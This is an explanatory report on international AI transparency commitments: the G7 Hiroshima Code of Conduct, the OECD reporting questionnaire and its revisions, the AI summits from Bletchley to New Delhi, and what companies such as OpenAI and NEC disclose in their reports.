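# International Commitments on AI Transparency: The G7 Hiroshima Process and the AI Summits

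## The forums, the documents and the kinds of disclosure

International commitments on AI transparency are promises by AI companies, and sometimes by governments, to disclose how developers build, test and control advanced AI. Nearly all date from 2023 or later. Some come from the Hiroshima Process, the work on advanced AI that the Group of Seven (G7) began in May 2023. The rest come mostly from a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The commitments mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

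Most of these commitments are voluntary, so no court or regulator can enforce them as such. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that grew out of the Bletchley summit, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### The G7 and the OECD

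The G7 is an informal partnership of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. It works by consensus and, as Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* explains, has neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat. The founders wanted this informality. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*, the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt disliked the formality of larger international settings. Six countries held the first summit in 1975 to discuss the economy after the first oil crisis.

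The G7 has no staff, only a presidency that passes to another member each January. The presiding country sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7* (2025), supplies the resources for the group's work. Personal representatives of the leaders, known as sherpas, prepare the summits. The leaders' agreements have no legal force. They still carry political weight, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, because other countries and international organisations look to the decisions of seven large economies.

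For AI, this means that a different country sets the agenda each year. Japan launched the Hiroshima Process in 2023, and Italy made it a priority in 2024 to spread the resulting code of conduct. Canada's 2025 presidency produced a leaders' statement on AI for prosperity, which dealt with getting smaller businesses to adopt the technology. France put a session with AI executives on the programme of the June 2026 summit at Évian. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that this was only the second time G7 leaders had planned a formal summit session with people from the private sector. The United States takes the chair in 2027. A group like this can start initiatives easily, but it is poorly suited to running a questionnaire year after year, since the next presidency may give priority to another subject, such as critical minerals.

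The G7 has no permanent staff, so it draws on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The OECD has long supplied G7 presidencies with evidence, data and expertise on subjects such as international taxation and climate policy. The G7 leaders involved it in the Hiroshima Process from the start. In their May 2023 communiqué, they told ministers to set up the process in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another international body. In a statement that October, the leaders called on developers to commit to the new Code of Conduct, a list of 11 actions. Their call left open how anyone would find out whether developers were following the code.

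In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to solve that problem. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between July and September with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). It launched the finished reporting framework in February 2025, during Canada's presidency. In May 2026, during France's, it launched a shorter second version aimed at small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The scheme might well not have survived these changes of presidency without the OECD as a permanent host.

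The OECD receives the reports, publishes them and analyses the results, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Each report remains an organisation's own account of itself. The French ministry describes the outcome of the 2024 summit as a mechanism to certify those who successfully apply the Code, which overstates the OECD's role.

### The summits

The AI summits have no fixed membership, and the theme has moved with the host.

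The United Kingdom convened the first AI summit on 1–2 November 2023 to discuss the safety of frontier AI, with misuse and loss of control among the main concerns. Before the meeting it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, a request that the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, which was still about safety but put more emphasis on safety institutes and promises by companies. France held the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 and widened the programme to five topics, which the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists as public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India's summit in New Delhi, on 16–20 February 2026, was about adoption and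 development, especially in poorer countries. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives its motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. But support for the declarations grew overall, from 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley to 92 countries, the EU and a UN agency at New Delhi, although only a small group backed the Seoul text and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris one.

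The trend in the word count matches the summits' programmes, although counting a word is a crude test and the New Delhi declaration does address "secure and trusted" AI. The trend matters for disclosure because the host's theme shapes what companies promise to reveal. Companies promised at Seoul to publish how they would handle severe risks, and at New Delhi to publish how people use their products.

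### What companies disclose, and to whom

A developer can disclose its policies, such as a safety framework, which sets out how it will measure severe risks and what it will do when a model passes a set threshold. It can also disclose test results and facts about a particular model, such as the computing power and kinds of data used to train it and the uses it suits. Once the model is in use, the developer can disclose incidents, meaning cases in which the system caused serious harm or nearly did.

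Any of these may go to the public, governments, customers or other developers. A government may need to prepare for a model's arrival, while a business customer wants to compare products and a rival developer wants to know which safeguards work. Documents written only for internal use are not disclosure. Bogen and colleagues stress that what a company publishes about its risk management is typically less detailed than what it keeps on file.

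Suppose a Canadian company called Larch is about to release a model. Its testers find that the model gives real help with one step in making a dangerous pathogen. Larch adds a filter, tests again, and concludes that the risk is now below its own threshold.

The public might learn from the system card, which Larch publishes with the model, that the model passed its biological tests with safeguards in place. The Canadian government might privately get the test questions, a description of the filter, and the scores from before and after it was added, because publishing these would help people get round the filter. France, where Larch also plans to sell the model, might get the test results from the Canadian government. At Bletchley, a group of governments said they would plan to share test results with other countries where a model will be in use, when they can do so safely, according to the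 UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). A hospital that licenses the model needs to know that the filter will sometimes block legitimate questions about viruses. A rival developer would want to know what the unfiltered model could do, since its own model may be able to do the same.

This example therefore has five partial versions of one finding. Only Larch and the Canadian government have enough information to judge whether the sentence in the system card is fair.

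The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at Seoul allow them to disclose less to the public than to trusted actors. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies commit to being transparent with the public about how they carry out their promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give the fuller detail to trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters.

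Risk and commercial secrecy are different reasons to withhold information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, examines what a company could disclose before it starts training a model. Security is the clearer case, and Belfield suggests that the company could tell the public whether it thinks its security meets its commitments, and tell the government which of five standard security levels it has reached and what physical, personnel and computer defences it uses. Belfield leaves open whether the company should disclose training dates and computing power. Disclosing them can reveal its costs and release plans to competitors, but would also let schools, job centres and outside testers prepare.

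Belfield argues that privately sharing commercially sensitive facts with a few rivals might raise competition-law problems, whereas giving such facts to the public or to a government should not. A third party or a government could act as a go-between for rivals.

Belfield also says that the length of a training run, its computing power, the size of the dataset and the expected ability of the model should be roughly proportional to one another. This counts against splitting up the figures too much, because someone who has all four can check a company's forecast against the rest and ask questions if they do not fit, while someone who has only one can check very little.

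The Seoul text does not appoint anyone to judge what counts as disproportionate, so in practice the company decides. If Larch withheld an embarrassing test result and cited commercial sensitivity, an outside reader could not tell whether that was the real reason.

### What follows when someone breaks a promise

It is more useful to ask who has promised something in these documents, and what happens if they don't do it, than to rely on the documents' titles. On 9 November 2026 the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and filed it under "diplomatic statement". Yet its signatories include ten companies and four civil society organisations as well as six states, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine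 ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

A declaration by states records a position that governments share. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Developers promised nothing in the declaration, so a developer that stays silent breaks no commitment, and neither does a government whose encouragement goes unanswered. The EU approved the 2025 Paris statement expressly as a non-binding instrument. A breach leads at most to diplomatic embarrassment, which outsiders can increase by tracking compliance. Kirton puts G7 members' compliance with the AI and quantum commitments of the 2018 and 2025 summits at 74%, but this figure covers only governments and doesn't show whether any company disclosed anything.

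Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) on 21 May 2024. The same day, sixteen companies separately pledged to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Because the pledge specified the companies, the document and the deadline, anyone could check whether a company had published its framework, but the penalty for missing the deadline was bad publicity. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA thought the Paris Call lacked effective enforcement too.

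A code is a standing list of good conduct that any developer may adopt. A company that ignores the Hiroshima Code breaks a promise only if it has publicly said that it applies the Code, because that statement is a pledge.

A reporting scheme gives companies a common set of questions, a place to publish their answers and an invitation to update them. Companies are not fined for failing to report or for reporting inaccurately. A missing report is easy to spot. At the launch, OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to report, so readers could look for their reports. Inaccuracies are much harder to catch because each company is describing itself.

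Unlike a voluntary commitment, a law applies whether or not the company agrees, and a public authority can demand the information and punish a refusal. Belfield notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to provide information similar to some of what they might otherwise volunteer before training.

### The main instruments

In order of date, the main voluntary instruments that bear on disclosure are these:

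| Date | Instrument | Who promises | What they disclose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Code of Conduct (code) | Developers that choose to apply it | Public reporting on AI systems, among 11 actions | Bogen and colleagues |
| Before November 2023 | Safety policies for Bletchley (government request) | Developers that chose to respond | Company policies, to the public | UK government |
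| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (declaration) | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing themselves; they encourage developers to be open about plans to manage dangerous capabilities | UK government |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing (declaration) | Ten countries and the EU | Test results, to other governments | UK government |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments (pledge) | Sixteen companies at first | Safety frameworks, to the public; further detail, to home governments and other trusted actors | AGORA |
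| February 2025; revised May 2026 | Hiroshima reporting framework (reporting scheme) | Organisations that choose to report | Risk management practices, to the public | OECD |
| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments (pledge) | Thirteen companies | Anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to the public | Singh and colleagues |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call (joint declaration and pledge) | Six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations at first | Alerts about serious incidents, among the signatories' other promises | Stanciuc |

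## The Hiroshima Code of Conduct and its reporting questionnaire

The G7 took nearly 21 months after the Hiroshima summit of May 2023 to produce a questionnaire that companies could fill in. Within the first six months, it agreed on what developers should do, but it took more than another year to work out how they would report on it.

### From the summit to the questionnaire

The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) describes the original task as establishing international rules for advanced AI. The process began with a report on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The OECD's staff wrote the report, and digital ministers welcomed it on 7 September 2023, according to the G7 Research Group.

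On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders also welcomed a set of 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the Code of Conduct, which gives more detailed guidance on the same 11 points. The G7 (2023) promised to review and update both documents as the technology changed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, maintains a page titled *Hiroshima AI Process*, and the official documents listed there up to December 2025 do not include a revised Code. The OECD has revised the questionnaire instead.

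Digital ministers completed the package on 1 December 2023 and called it the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It combines the OECD's study, the guiding principles, the Code and a programme of joint projects. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* also extended the 11 principles to everyone involved in the life of an AI system, according to their role and capacity. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model therefore had principles to follow from December 2023, but the Code still addressed only developers.

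In the Code's preamble, the G7 promised only to develop proposals for monitoring. Its ministers followed up at Trento, Italy, on 15 March 2024. An annex to their declaration, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, contains a plan to "identify, develop, and introduce" ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code if they have voluntarily committed to it.

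The ministers said they wanted monitoring to make developers more accountable and to understand the Code's impact. A questionnaire is better suited to accountability than to measuring impact, because when a company describes its testing, readers cannot tell whether it would have tested less without the Code.

The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 organisations in the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a German research centre, a French public testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Several of these companies later answered the questionnaire themselves. Their involvement probably made it easier to answer, and may also be why none of the questions asks for a test result.

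The pilot of the questionnaire ran from 9 July to 6 September 2024. According to the UK government, participants came from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. None came from France, or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency. Besides large developers, the group included start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI for compliance. G7 members received the results on 18 September. The remaining work was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut duplication, build an online form and design a brand for organisations that took part. The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and set the first reporting deadline for mid-April.

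### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to developers of "the most advanced AI systems". It contains no threshold of computing power or ability that would settle which systems these are. Universities, charities and public bodies may endorse it as well as companies. In brief, the actions are to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
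2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what systems can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
4. work towards sharing information and reporting incidents;
5. develop, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. develop ways for users to identify AI-generated content;
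8. give priority to research that reduces risks;
9. give priority to AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change and health;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate;
11. manage the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 asks developers to take these actions in proportion to the risk "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This wording suggests that the Code is a stopgap.

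The Code's verbs vary by action. Under Action 1, organisations "commit" to pay attention to seven kinds of risk, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Under Action 8, they "commit" to conduct and invest in research, and Action 6 includes "a commitment" to have a process for managing security vulnerabilities. The word does not appear in Actions 3, 4, 5 and 7, the main ones on disclosure, where organisations mostly "should" do something or "are encouraged" to do it. The choice of verb has no legal effect, but it suggests that governments were more willing to press developers on testing and security than on publishing information.

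### What developers should disclose

Action 3 has the plainest instruction of the four: "Publicly report". Developers should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases". In practice, these are model cards or system cards. The reports should include details of safety evaluations, the model's capacities and significant limits, an assessment of its effects on society, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But the G7 introduces this list with "for example", so a developer that left out its red-teaming results could still say it had followed the Code.

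The G7 also left "significant" and "meaningful" undefined, and set no deadline for publishing a report. Larch, the imaginary developer whose model could help with a dangerous pathogen, might later release an update that improves the model's knowledge of biology without changing the model's name. Larch itself would decide whether the update was a significant release. Even if Larch decided it was, the company could publish the report months after customers started using the new version.

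The intended readers are the businesses that deploy a system and the people who use it. Reports should be clear enough to help them interpret its output and use it properly. That is a lower standard than requiring enough detail for outside experts to check the developer's conclusions.

The information under Action 4 is more sensitive. It includes evaluation reports, security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round a system's safeguards. The instruction is also much weaker. Developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", which a company could do for years without sharing or reporting anything. The word "appropriate" occurs four times in the text of the action, twice to qualify the sharing of information. Under the action, developers should also protect intellectual property when they report.

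The possible recipients are other developers, governments, civil society, academics and the public. The Code does not name an office to receive reports, define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Larch's discovery about the pathogen would clearly count as a dangerous capability. If Larch told neither its government nor its rivals, it could reply that it had not thought sharing appropriate, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong. Action 2 adds only that developers are "encouraged" to keep suitable records of reported incidents, which does not involve disclosing them.

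Action 5 is firmer because its heading includes the word "disclose", and organisations "are expected to establish and disclose" their AI governance policies and the arrangements for carrying them out. The word "expected" appears nowhere else in the Code. The wording is weaker for privacy policies, which organisations should disclose "where appropriate".

A governance policy should include processes to assess and reduce risks, and developers should update it regularly, but it need not specify a level of risk at which the developer would stop. A web page about Larch's ethics committee and its general approach to risk might be enough. Seven months later, the companies at Seoul made a more specific commitment to publish thresholds for severe risks.

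Under Action 7, developers should "develop and deploy" reliable ways to show people where content came from, such as watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content. The data attached to the content should identify the service or model that created it, but need not identify the user. Developers should also "endeavor" to offer tools for checking whether content came from a particular system. The G7 only encourages developers to use labels that tell people they are talking to an AI.

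The main qualification here is "where technically feasible". This leaves a company less freedom than "where appropriate", because an outside engineer can dispute a claim that watermarking is impossible by showing that it works, but whether sharing a report is appropriate depends on the company's own view of its interests and risks.

The Code barely covers some facts that researchers and regulators often want. It does not ask developers to disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. On training data, Action 11 makes only the weak suggestion that appropriate measures "could include transparency".

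### How an organisation reports

Version 1 of the reporting framework was open to organisations in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, an older set of principles. Eligible organisations filled in an online form and had to answer every question.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven parts:

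| Part | Questions | Code actions | Example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How the organisation tests whether a model is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it limits access to unreleased models |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether it publishes clear reports on capabilities and limits |
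| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether it reports information about incidents publicly |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Whether it uses labels or watermarks |
| Research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | How it supports research on safety and bias |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Whether it runs digital literacy programmes |

These questions are about how an organisation works, and a complete report need not name any model. Bogen and colleagues describe the aim as a bird's-eye view of the institution. The third part shows the limits of this approach. Under Action 3, a developer should publish its evaluations, and the OECD asks whether it does so, how often it updates the documents and what kinds of information they contain. Readers of a good answer learn where to look for the organisation's disclosures about its models, but the Hiroshima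 report does not replace those disclosures.

The questionnaire goes a little further than the Code on training data. Still, the OECD asks only whether the organisation provides information, "as appropriate", about the sources of its training data, including how it obtained data annotation (labelling examples for a model to learn from).

Many of the 39 questions have several parts. Question 1e covers the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risk, their caveats, who can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards people who do. A company with poor metrics but a generous reward scheme can write at length about the scheme. Only question 1d, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, calls for a yes or no answer.

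The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that completing the questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how readily available the information is. That seems optimistic for a large company, whose security, legal and research teams would all have to agree on the wording. Organisations must leave out confidential data.

Before submitting, the organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD rules for version 1, OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD may ask for supporting information that is not public, but does not have to. It publishes the whole report on its website and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process).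 Under the rules, a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

The sanction is removal from the brand page. This can happen if an organisation turns out to be ineligible, goes more than a year without a new report, or fails to answer a request for more information in time. It can also happen if someone finds that the organisation knowingly submitted an inaccurate report or did not act as it had reported. This last ground would be the most useful to the public, but the OECD does not assess the substance of reports, so it would have to learn of the mismatch from a journalist, a researcher, a former employee or a court case. The rules contain no procedure for receiving such evidence.

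Version 1 of the questionnaire required organisations to complete it at least every 12 months, but the OECD's announcements used softer language from the start. In April 2025, its *A milestone in international AI transparency* "encouraged" organisations to update their reports each year, and the launch notice for version 2.0 "invited" them to.

### What version 2.0 changed

Companies told the OECD they were unsure whether their answers should cover the whole organisation or a particular system, and whether to answer as a developer or as a user of someone else's model. Readers found the answers hard to compare. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP.

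The OECD tested version 2.0 of the questionnaire with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new version kept the seven parts but added tick-boxes to many questions, usually with space for a written explanation. It also added questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These questions were overdue. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the first 31 organisations to report under version 2.0 build or deploy agents.

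The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* begins with a question about the organisation's role, and the organisation may choose more than one. A model developer designs and trains models, an application developer builds products on top of them, and a deployer puts such products to use. Larch would be a model developer, and the hospital that licenses its model would be a deployer.

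Symbols beside each question show which of these roles the OECD recommends it for. All three groups should describe how they classify risks, for example, whereas the question about secure testing environments is for model and application developers. These are only recommendations, so organisations may also answer other questions that are relevant to them. The symbols should spare a hospital from repeatedly writing "not applicable". They also bring the questionnaire closer to the December 2023 principles, which already covered everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle.

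The first question illustrates the change in style. In version 1, the OECD asked how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks", and provided an empty box for the answer. Larch could have filled it with three paragraphs about privacy, bias and security without saying what level of risk it would refuse to accept.

Version 2.0 would first give Larch five boxes to tick: it has an internal system for classifying risks, it has set thresholds for dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards, it follows outside standards, it consults outsiders, or it does something else. A second question requires a written answer about the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless the organisation reduces them. A note to this question refers to the kind of threshold in the Seoul commitments, so the OECD now uses the G7's questionnaire to follow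 up a promise that companies made at a summit.

This is an improvement because readers would notice if Larch left the threshold box empty, and they could count how many other developers had done the same. Larch could still avoid stating a threshold, because an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision criteria instead.

The questions on incidents also became more specific. In version 1, an organisation said whether it shared information about incidents with relevant others, and whether it did so publicly. In version 2.0, it must say whether it receives reports, shares them or does both, and describe the type of information it shares. It also marks which of a dozen groups, including regulators, customers, academics and the general public, have access to its reporting channels, and whether that access is permanent or depends on the case. A reader could use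 these answers to find out where to send a report about Larch's model, whereas answers to version 1 might not have shown this.

Tick-boxes, however, let an organisation see what a good answer looks like. It can tick "independent third-party red teaming" in a second, and the tick does not show who did the testing, on which model or with what result. With an open text box, the organisation has to describe its practices in its own words, and even a vague answer is informative. The written answers that follow some of the lists are therefore the more valuable part of a version 2.0 report.

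Some of the questionnaire's checkboxes also use phrases from the arguments AI developers make to defend training on copyrighted work without permission. Among the safeguards for "lawful data use" in AI training, an organisation can tick that its training makes "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data, or that it prepares data through a "transformative" process. An organisation that ticks either box is stating a legal position, but a reader who only counts ticks would record it as a protective measure.

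The new form is also linked to other schemes. One box, on testing models in under-represented languages, reflects the New Delhi commitments. Another covers whether national AI safety institutes took part in an organisation's red-teaming. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that EU requirements also cover.

The OECD has not made its checks stricter. According to the disclaimer on its page for version 2.0, it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. The submitting organisation is responsible for accuracy and for any secrets it accidentally discloses.

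### How many organisations have reported

The OECD had published 19 reports by the end of April 2025, and it analysed the first 20 in a September 2025 study. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November. Infosys, an Indian technology company, added the 25th on 29 December, and the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026.

At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. It asked for reports by 1 September 2026 so that it could include them in its next review. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September.

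There is no separate count of reports filed by the 1 September deadline. The OECD's list assigns 16 of the 31 reports to the second quarter of 2026 and 15 to the third. If these labels show when organisations filed, between 16 and 31 reports met the deadline. The deadline no longer matters, because the OECD will now accept reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. The review had not appeared by the start of December 2026, although OECD staff had published two articles on early findings.

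Four more reports followed in November 2026. The list then had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, during France's G7 presidency.

The 60 reports come from far fewer than 60 organisations, since many reported twice. Of the roughly 55 pledging organisations that the OECD (2026) named at the launch, about 20 had a version 2.0 report on the list by 30 November. Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one. They have not broken the pledge, which had no deadline, but six months is far longer than the afternoon the form is supposed to take. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported even though they were not among the named organisations. Meta, which helped to develop the first questionnaire, does not appear on the list for either year.

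The yearly update has worked only in part. About 16 of the 25 organisations from 2025 reported again in 2026. The rest, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, had gone more than 12 months without reporting by the end of November. The version 1 rules make this a ground for removal from the brand page, though their old reports remain on the OECD's list. Most of the companies that reported again were late. Those that had reported by April 2025 were due again by April 2026, but none of their new reports came in before June. The OECD was still testing the new form in April, which made the deadline impractical, so it could hardly punish companies for missing it.

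The change of form also makes it harder to follow one company over time. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI now have two reports each, but each company answered different questions in a different format the second time. A practice that appears only in the second report may be new, or the company may have had it all along and ticked a box that did not exist in 2025.

### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

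Japan wanted support for the Hiroshima Process from beyond the G7. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments, on 2 May 2024 with 49 supporters. By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions.

Members support the process and its principles, but joining does not commit a government to disclose anything or to make its companies report. Joining also did not make those companies eligible to use version 1 of the questionnaire, because eligibility depended on a country's ties to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. The group's growth is therefore better evidence of diplomatic support than of transparency.

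The Friends Group has met in person twice, both times in Tokyo. At the first meeting, on 27–28 February 2025, it gained a companion body, the Partners' Community, with 16 founding organisations. Partners help the governments put the process into practice and encourage developers to report. The second meeting, on 15–16 March 2026, ended with the announcement of the group's Action Plan 2026.

The Partners' Community, which encourages developers to use the questionnaire, had 38 members by then. They include AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, international bodies such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, and civil society groups such as CAIDP and SaferAI. Companies can join without filing a report. Adobe, IBM and Palo Alto Networks are members, but none had a report on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026.

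## What companies' Hiroshima reports disclose

The first 24 Hiroshima reports total 500 pages, according to page counts that Bogen and colleagues list. Most of that text describes policies and procedures in general terms, and far less is specific enough for an outsider to check.

### One question, two companies

OpenAI and NEC, a Japanese technology company that sells mainly to other businesses, answered version 1 of the questionnaire in mid-April 2025. Each has since filed a report under version 2.0, but researchers have mainly studied the first round.

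Question 4f is about whether and how an organisation shares information on incidents.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists four channels through which the company shares information. It contacts customers, partners or researchers directly, makes the disclosures that regulators or the law require, publishes posts about incidents "with broader impact", and joins voluntary initiatives such as sharing red-teaming results. The company does this "when appropriate", after balancing transparency against security and confidentiality.

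This is a general assurance. OpenAI does not describe any incident, say how many it has shared, or give a rule for deciding which to publish. The word "appropriate" leaves OpenAI as much freedom here as in the Code, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove the answer wrong.

NEC Corporation's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in two sentences. The first is awkwardly worded but appears to mean that NEC customarily explains problems to each customer and makes improvements. The second is "Not publicly shared." NEC is less open than OpenAI about incidents, but its answer is more informative because readers know not to look for public incident reports from NEC, and a single one would contradict the answer.

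Neither company gives a link under question 4f, but under the next question OpenAI links to its reports on covert influence campaigns and state-affiliated groups that misused its models. Those reports cover real cases, so a reader who stopped at question 4f would underrate OpenAI's disclosures.

The balance differs on other questions. In the table below, a "fact" is specific enough to check, an "assurance" is too general to check, and a "link" sends readers elsewhere for the substance.

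| Question | OpenAI | NEC Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| How it classifies risks (1a) | Fact: a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development | Assurance: it assesses risks according to data flows and adds them to a company-wide list where necessary |
| How it tests models (1c) | Fact: more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined GPT-4o before its launch | Assurance: it requires or recommends security tests, depending on the security level |
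| Whether it rewards people who report flaws (1e) | Link: a programme that pays for reports of security flaws | Fact: it has no such programme |
| What it publishes about its systems (3a) | Links: system cards for named models | Links: company principles and annual reports. Fact: its detailed rules are confidential |
| Where its training data comes from (3d) | Assurance: system cards contain general information, limited by trade secrets | Assurance: it will provide information appropriately on request |
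| Whether it shares incidents (4f) | Assurance: it does so when appropriate | Fact: it does not share them publicly |
| How it labels AI-generated content (5b) | Fact: it attaches signed data on origin to images from named products | Assurance: it assumes that customers receive an explanation in advance |

Some of these facts are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the right software can look for the signed data in an OpenAI image. OpenAI names METR and Apollo Research as outside testers, and either organisation could object if it had never worked with the company. OpenAI also says that an independent third party audits its security at least once a year, but it does not name the auditor or give a result, so readers have to trust the company on this.

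NEC refers to "independent external testing" but explains that the testers can be an in-house team or security specialists from other NEC group companies, which few people would call independent. Its answer at least includes enough detail for readers to notice the discrepancy, and NEC says elsewhere that outsiders assess the security of its generative AI.

Both reports also contain answers that barely address the question. NEC listed the same six projects in reply to three questions about safety research, reducing AI's social and environmental risks, and increasing its social and environmental benefits. None of the projects concerns the environment. OpenAI answered a question about joint research on AI safety by referring readers to its answer on labelling AI-generated content.

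### Common practices and rare ones

The OECD's September 2025 working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analyses the first 20 reports. It summarises what the organisations wrote about their own practices under each of the questionnaire's seven parts. The OECD called its findings "preliminary insights".

The OECD's later page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, describes the same paper as an analysis of 25 reports. That cannot be right, because five of the 25 first-round reports, including those from Amazon and Hitachi, appeared between October and December 2025, after the paper came out.

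The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early account of the first 19 reports, found that larger companies often concentrated on harms to society as a whole, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations wrote about the problems of their own sector. Organisations that develop highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many organisations also used AI tools to help test their AI systems.

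What a company disclosed depended heavily on its customers. Companies that sell to consumers often published model cards or system cards, while those that sell to businesses mostly gave the information to their clients, often through contracts. OpenAI and NEC fit this pattern. A hospital that buys a system from a company like NEC may learn a good deal about its limits, but the hospital's patients will not find this information online. The OECD found thorough documentation of training data for some open-weight models, which anyone can download, but much less from other developers, especially those that sell to businesses.

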